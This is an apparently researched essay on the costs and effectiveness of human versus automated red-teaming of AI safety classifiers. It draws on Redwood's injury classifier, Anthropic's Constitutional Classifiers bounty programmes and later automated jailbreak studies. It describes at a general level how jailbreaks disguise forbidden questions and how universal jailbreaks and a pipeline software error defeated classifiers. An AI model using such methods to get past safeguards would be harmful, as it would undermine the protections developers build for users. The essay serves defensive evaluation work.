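Ziegler's argument that a reliable automatic judge should itself become the classifier also applies to any automatic method of finding a classifier's mistakes. A developer could make the method part of the classifier, but would then have to start searching again for the mistakes that remain. Redwood's team called this a no-free-lunch theorem in 2021, early in the injury project.

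Suppose a classifier passes 10,000 sentences, ten of which describe an injury. A person labelling them at random would read 1,000 for each injury found, which would cost $330 at Redwood's prices. A second model flags 100 of the sentences, and five of those describe an injury. Labelling only the flagged sentences takes 20 labels for each injury found, which costs $6.60.

But the developer could block all 100 flagged sentences without labelling any. That would halve the missed injuries and block just under 1 percent of the harmless sentences. Five injuries would remain among the other 9,900 sentences, and finding one at random would then take 1,980 labels, or about $650.

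The same reasoning applies to less obvious methods. If the classifier rejects 99 of the story generator's sentences and then accepts one, the accepted sentence is suspicious. Redwood could have sent such sentences to labellers, but it could also have made the filter stricter after each rejection.

A reader suggested finding the story generator's internal representation of violence and using it to produce many violent passages that differ in other ways. One of the researchers replied that training a classifier already amounts to finding that representation. The researcher added that passages that activate it strongly would be easy cases, and that the mistakes that matter are injuries that don't activate it. The reader thought even a crude version would be a better starting point than random sampling. That is probably true for collecting ordinary examples of violence, but it doesn't address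 the injuries a model fails to recognise.

### How far the argument holds

A method that finds mistakes may be too slow or take too much compute to run on every input. Redwood's team acknowledged this about running several models together. A developer can save compute by running the larger model on only some inputs. In one design from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a small classifier checks everything and sends about 10 percent of it to a classifier that uses three times as much compute. Together they use 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43 percent, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. But attacks that the small classifier misses never reach the larger one. And no filter can repeat an attacker's long search for every user message.

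Another option is distillation, or training the target model to copy the other model's answers. Redwood's team thought that if only distillation remained, the core of the problem was probably solved. Anthropic trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a chatbot's internal numbers, to copy the scores of a full-sized classifier. The probe took almost no computation to run and was nearly as good as a separate small classifier at stopping recorded human attacks. However, training on the original labels worked about as well, so the copying seems to have added little. Distillation also can't correct a mistake that both models make.

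Human labels can correct it, as Filan pointed out to Ziegler. In the example above, neither model can distinguish the five flagged sentences that describe an injury from the 95 that don't. People can find those five for $33, while finding five injuries by random sampling would cost about $1,650. After training on those labels, the classifier may learn to block sentences like the five and pass sentences like the other 95. Automatic search is therefore useful for choosing what people read, even when it can't replace them.

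The argument also leaves out the information an attacker has about its own attack. An attacking model that disguises a forbidden question still has the original, but a classifier in a real product receives only the disguised version. A judge can compare the chatbot's answer with the original question and detect a success that the classifier missed. The developer can't give the classifier the same information, because real attackers don't submit the original question with the disguised one.

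This helps explain why automated attacks work better on chatbots than they did on Redwood's classifier. The judge can still be wrong, and the disguise may change the question so much that the answer is harmless. But if the attacks usually stay close to their original goal, a developer can get useful labels without paying anyone to write prompts or read answers.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

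Anthropic used this advantage on a large scale in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its staff wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmless list included high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, so that the classifiers would learn not to block them.

A language model without safety training wrote questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. Automatic translation, rewording and known jailbreak styles made the examples more varied. The same kind of unrestricted model also wrote new attacks for the forbidden questions from descriptions of known techniques. Anthropic trained one classifier to check users' messages and another to check the chatbot's answers as it wrote them.

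Each example's label came from the rule that produced it. People wrote the rules and later tested the finished system, but they didn't have to write or label each training example. When Anthropic wanted to cover a new danger, it could change the rules and generate new data.

The human testing was much more laborious. For the 2025 prototype, 800 people applied to a bounty programme run by the security company HackerOne, and Anthropic invited 405 of them. About 183 put in the estimated 4,720 hours described earlier, but none got all ten forbidden answers with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives. When Anthropic required full detail, no report contained more than five answers, and nobody got more than six across all their reports. Almost $3,000 of the $95,000 payout went on surveys about how long people had worked.

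Many of the best-scoring attacks exploited the automatic grading more than the classifiers. Some answers scored well because they were long and covered many related facts, but they were probably much less useful to a real attacker than their scores suggested. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a different set of ten questions could have made the system look considerably stronger or weaker.

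A public test in February 2025 went worse for the defence. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with a demonstration chatbot in about a week. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question. Another used a borderline universal jailbreak, and the other two needed several methods.

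### What the later tests found

The successor paper, from January 2026, compares four versions of the system. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The maximum payment for an attack was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the programme.

| System | Human attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost, compared with the older design |
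| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design: separate checks of questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Production system: a probe, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% |

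The production system refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, while the 2025 prototype had refused about 44 percent. The low number of vulnerabilities found in the production system is weaker evidence of progress, because at the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered about 3.7 on average, with about a one-in-eight chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the payments from one programme to the next. For the last two systems, it raised rewards for universal attacks and cut them for partial ones, which may have changed how people spent their time.

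People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. The person who found its one high-risk vulnerability reported 30 hours of work. At the $139 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid experts, those 30 hours would cost about $4,200 and all 1,736 about $241,000. A developer paying wages would have to pay for all the hours, because nobody knows beforehand who will succeed.

Bounty programmes can miss attacks that better-equipped people find. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the system that uses both a small and a larger classifier. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

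### What an automated attack costs

Shen and colleagues ran 42 automated attacks, one for each combination of six chatbots and seven harmful goals. The fees for the attacking and target models came to $2.80, or 6.7 cents an attack. That total excludes fees for the three judge models, which debated each result before voting.

The success rate depends on the definition of success. In three runs of the same 42 attacks, 97.6 to 100 percent succeeded when an answer had to meet only one of three essential criteria, and 66.7 to 78.6 percent (71.4 percent on average) succeeded when it had to meet all three.

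At the average rate, the model fees are about 9 cents per full success. The table adds the cost of having a person check each attack, assuming people would confirm exactly the successes the judge models counted.

| Who checks each attack | Cost of checking | Total cost per full success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge models only | Not included | $0.09 |
| A labeller at Redwood's price | $0.33 | $0.56 |
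| An expert who takes five minutes, at $139 an hour | $11.58 | $16 |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, a successful attack by an expert cost $52. For the same money, a developer could get more than 500 automated successes without human checking, about 90 if ordinary labellers check them, or three if experts do. Human checking is probably necessary, because in a small trial on labelled answers, the judge models caught 19 of the 20 harmful ones but also flagged about five of the 14 harmless ones.

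Even the adjusted figures don't show that the machine is three times or 500 times better value. Zhang and colleagues' experts attacked AI agents, some of them behind a new defence, while Shen and colleagues attacked chatbots with no added moderation. The judge models also gave the attacker feedback during the conversation, a big advantage that a real attacker wouldn't have.

An "attempt" can also mean very different amounts of work. Zhang and colleagues' experts made about 20 attempts an hour, at nearly $7 each. People attacking Anthropic's production system made about 114 an hour, which would cost $1.22 each at the same wage. An automated attack in Shen and colleagues' study was a whole conversation of up to 15 turns. Anthropic's testers would look more than five times cheaper per attempt than Zhang and colleagues' experts, even though Anthropic's system was a much harder target.

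Repeated tries distort success rates in a similar way. An attacker that succeeds on 2 percent of tries, each independent of the others, will succeed at least once in 50 tries about 64 percent of the time. A paper that counts the best of 50 tries will therefore report 64 percent for the same attacker that scores 2 percent in a paper that counts single tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to comparing patients' three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. They argue that success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and the measurements are valid.

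Human attempts also include a lot of exploration. When Anthropic replayed a sample of its testers' prompts on a model without any safety training, only about 16 percent produced an answer that counted as a success. The rate was low partly because testers had often changed their questions to get past the classifiers, and the changed questions no longer led to the forbidden answer.

Building an automated attacker also costs money. Two 40-hour weeks of an engineer's time at $139 an hour would cost about $11,000, the price of more than 200 successful attacks by Zhang and colleagues' experts. That may be a good investment for a developer who retests every new model, but a poor one for a single test. Ready-made tools are reducing this cost. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* reports that its agent cut the work of assembling attacks and scoring methods from weeks to hours.

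### People and machines against the same classifiers

Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (October 2026) describes a fairer comparison, which tested an automated system against safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic combined eight bounty challenges with three generations of its classifiers, then compared the system with the best human submissions from programmes held between 20 April and 11 September. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equally well in the other. Anthropic also judged the system's findings more serious overall.

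The system finished in 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes stayed open for weeks or months. The system greatly reduced waiting time, but we can't tell how much labour or money it saved, because bounty hunters don't work continuously and the report gives no computing cost. The 24 comparisons also reuse the same eight challenges, so a method that suited one challenge may have won three times.

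Even with those limits, the result is strong evidence that automated attackers can now beat bounty hunters when someone has already defined the goal and the standard for success. It is consistent with an earlier result from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose fully automated attack beat Anthropic's classifiers after more than 3,700 hours of human testing had produced only one complete success. Neither result compares automated attackers with the government specialists who test these systems over long periods.

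### What people still find

No late-2026 study seems to give people and automated attackers the same target and list the failures that only the people found. The available evidence suggests that people are most useful when nobody has yet specified what to look for.

Feffer and colleagues' November 2026 review of red-teaming instructions found that people can use their judgement to turn a description of a situation into an attack, while instructions for automated attackers usually have to spell out the methods. People also tend to move between attacking and evaluating, which automated systems usually assign to separate models. A person can decide that an unexpected harmful answer matters even if it wasn't the goal, but an automated attacker may discard it because it scores badly on the goal. The review covers how developers set up the work, though, and didn't count the failures that people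 and automated attackers found.

Park and colleagues reached a similar view from earlier studies of red-teaming practice. Automation gives wider coverage and finds broad classes of risk, but it lacks the understanding of context and the ethical reasoning needed to recognise some real harms. A successful attack may make a model break a written rule without helping anyone do harm, and an answer that follows every rule may still hurt a particular user.

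Judging severity often takes an expert. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends that security experts judge whether the software an AI agent has built is dangerous. The same program can protect a network or break into one, and most people who ask for it are defenders. The paper also scores the request separately from the response, and counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. An automated attacker trained only to get forbidden answers wouldn't look for such refusals.

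People can also notice faults outside the model. During Anthropic's 2025 test, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists such errors among the project's main lessons, because they can defeat even a perfect classifier. An automated attacker using the same interface could also exploit the fault, but Anthropic had to investigate to learn that retraining the classifier wouldn't fix it.

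Experts can do more when they have time and access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that sustained work with American and British government testers uncovered more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations could. The testers saw the classifiers' scores and, at critical times, spoke to Anthropic's staff every day. Their results reflect that access as well as their skill, so a developer who hires experts but gives them only the public chatbot should expect weaker results.

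Automated attackers make human attacks harder to price. If they have already found 80 percent of the failures an expert finds, only one in five of the expert's successes is new. At $52 a success, each new failure costs $260, not counting the cost of checking whether it matters. A developer can measure the overlap by running the automated attacker first and having people compare its findings with the expert's. If experts keep finding the same failures as the automated attacker, they should stop attacking the familiar goals and look for failures the automated tests don't yet cover.
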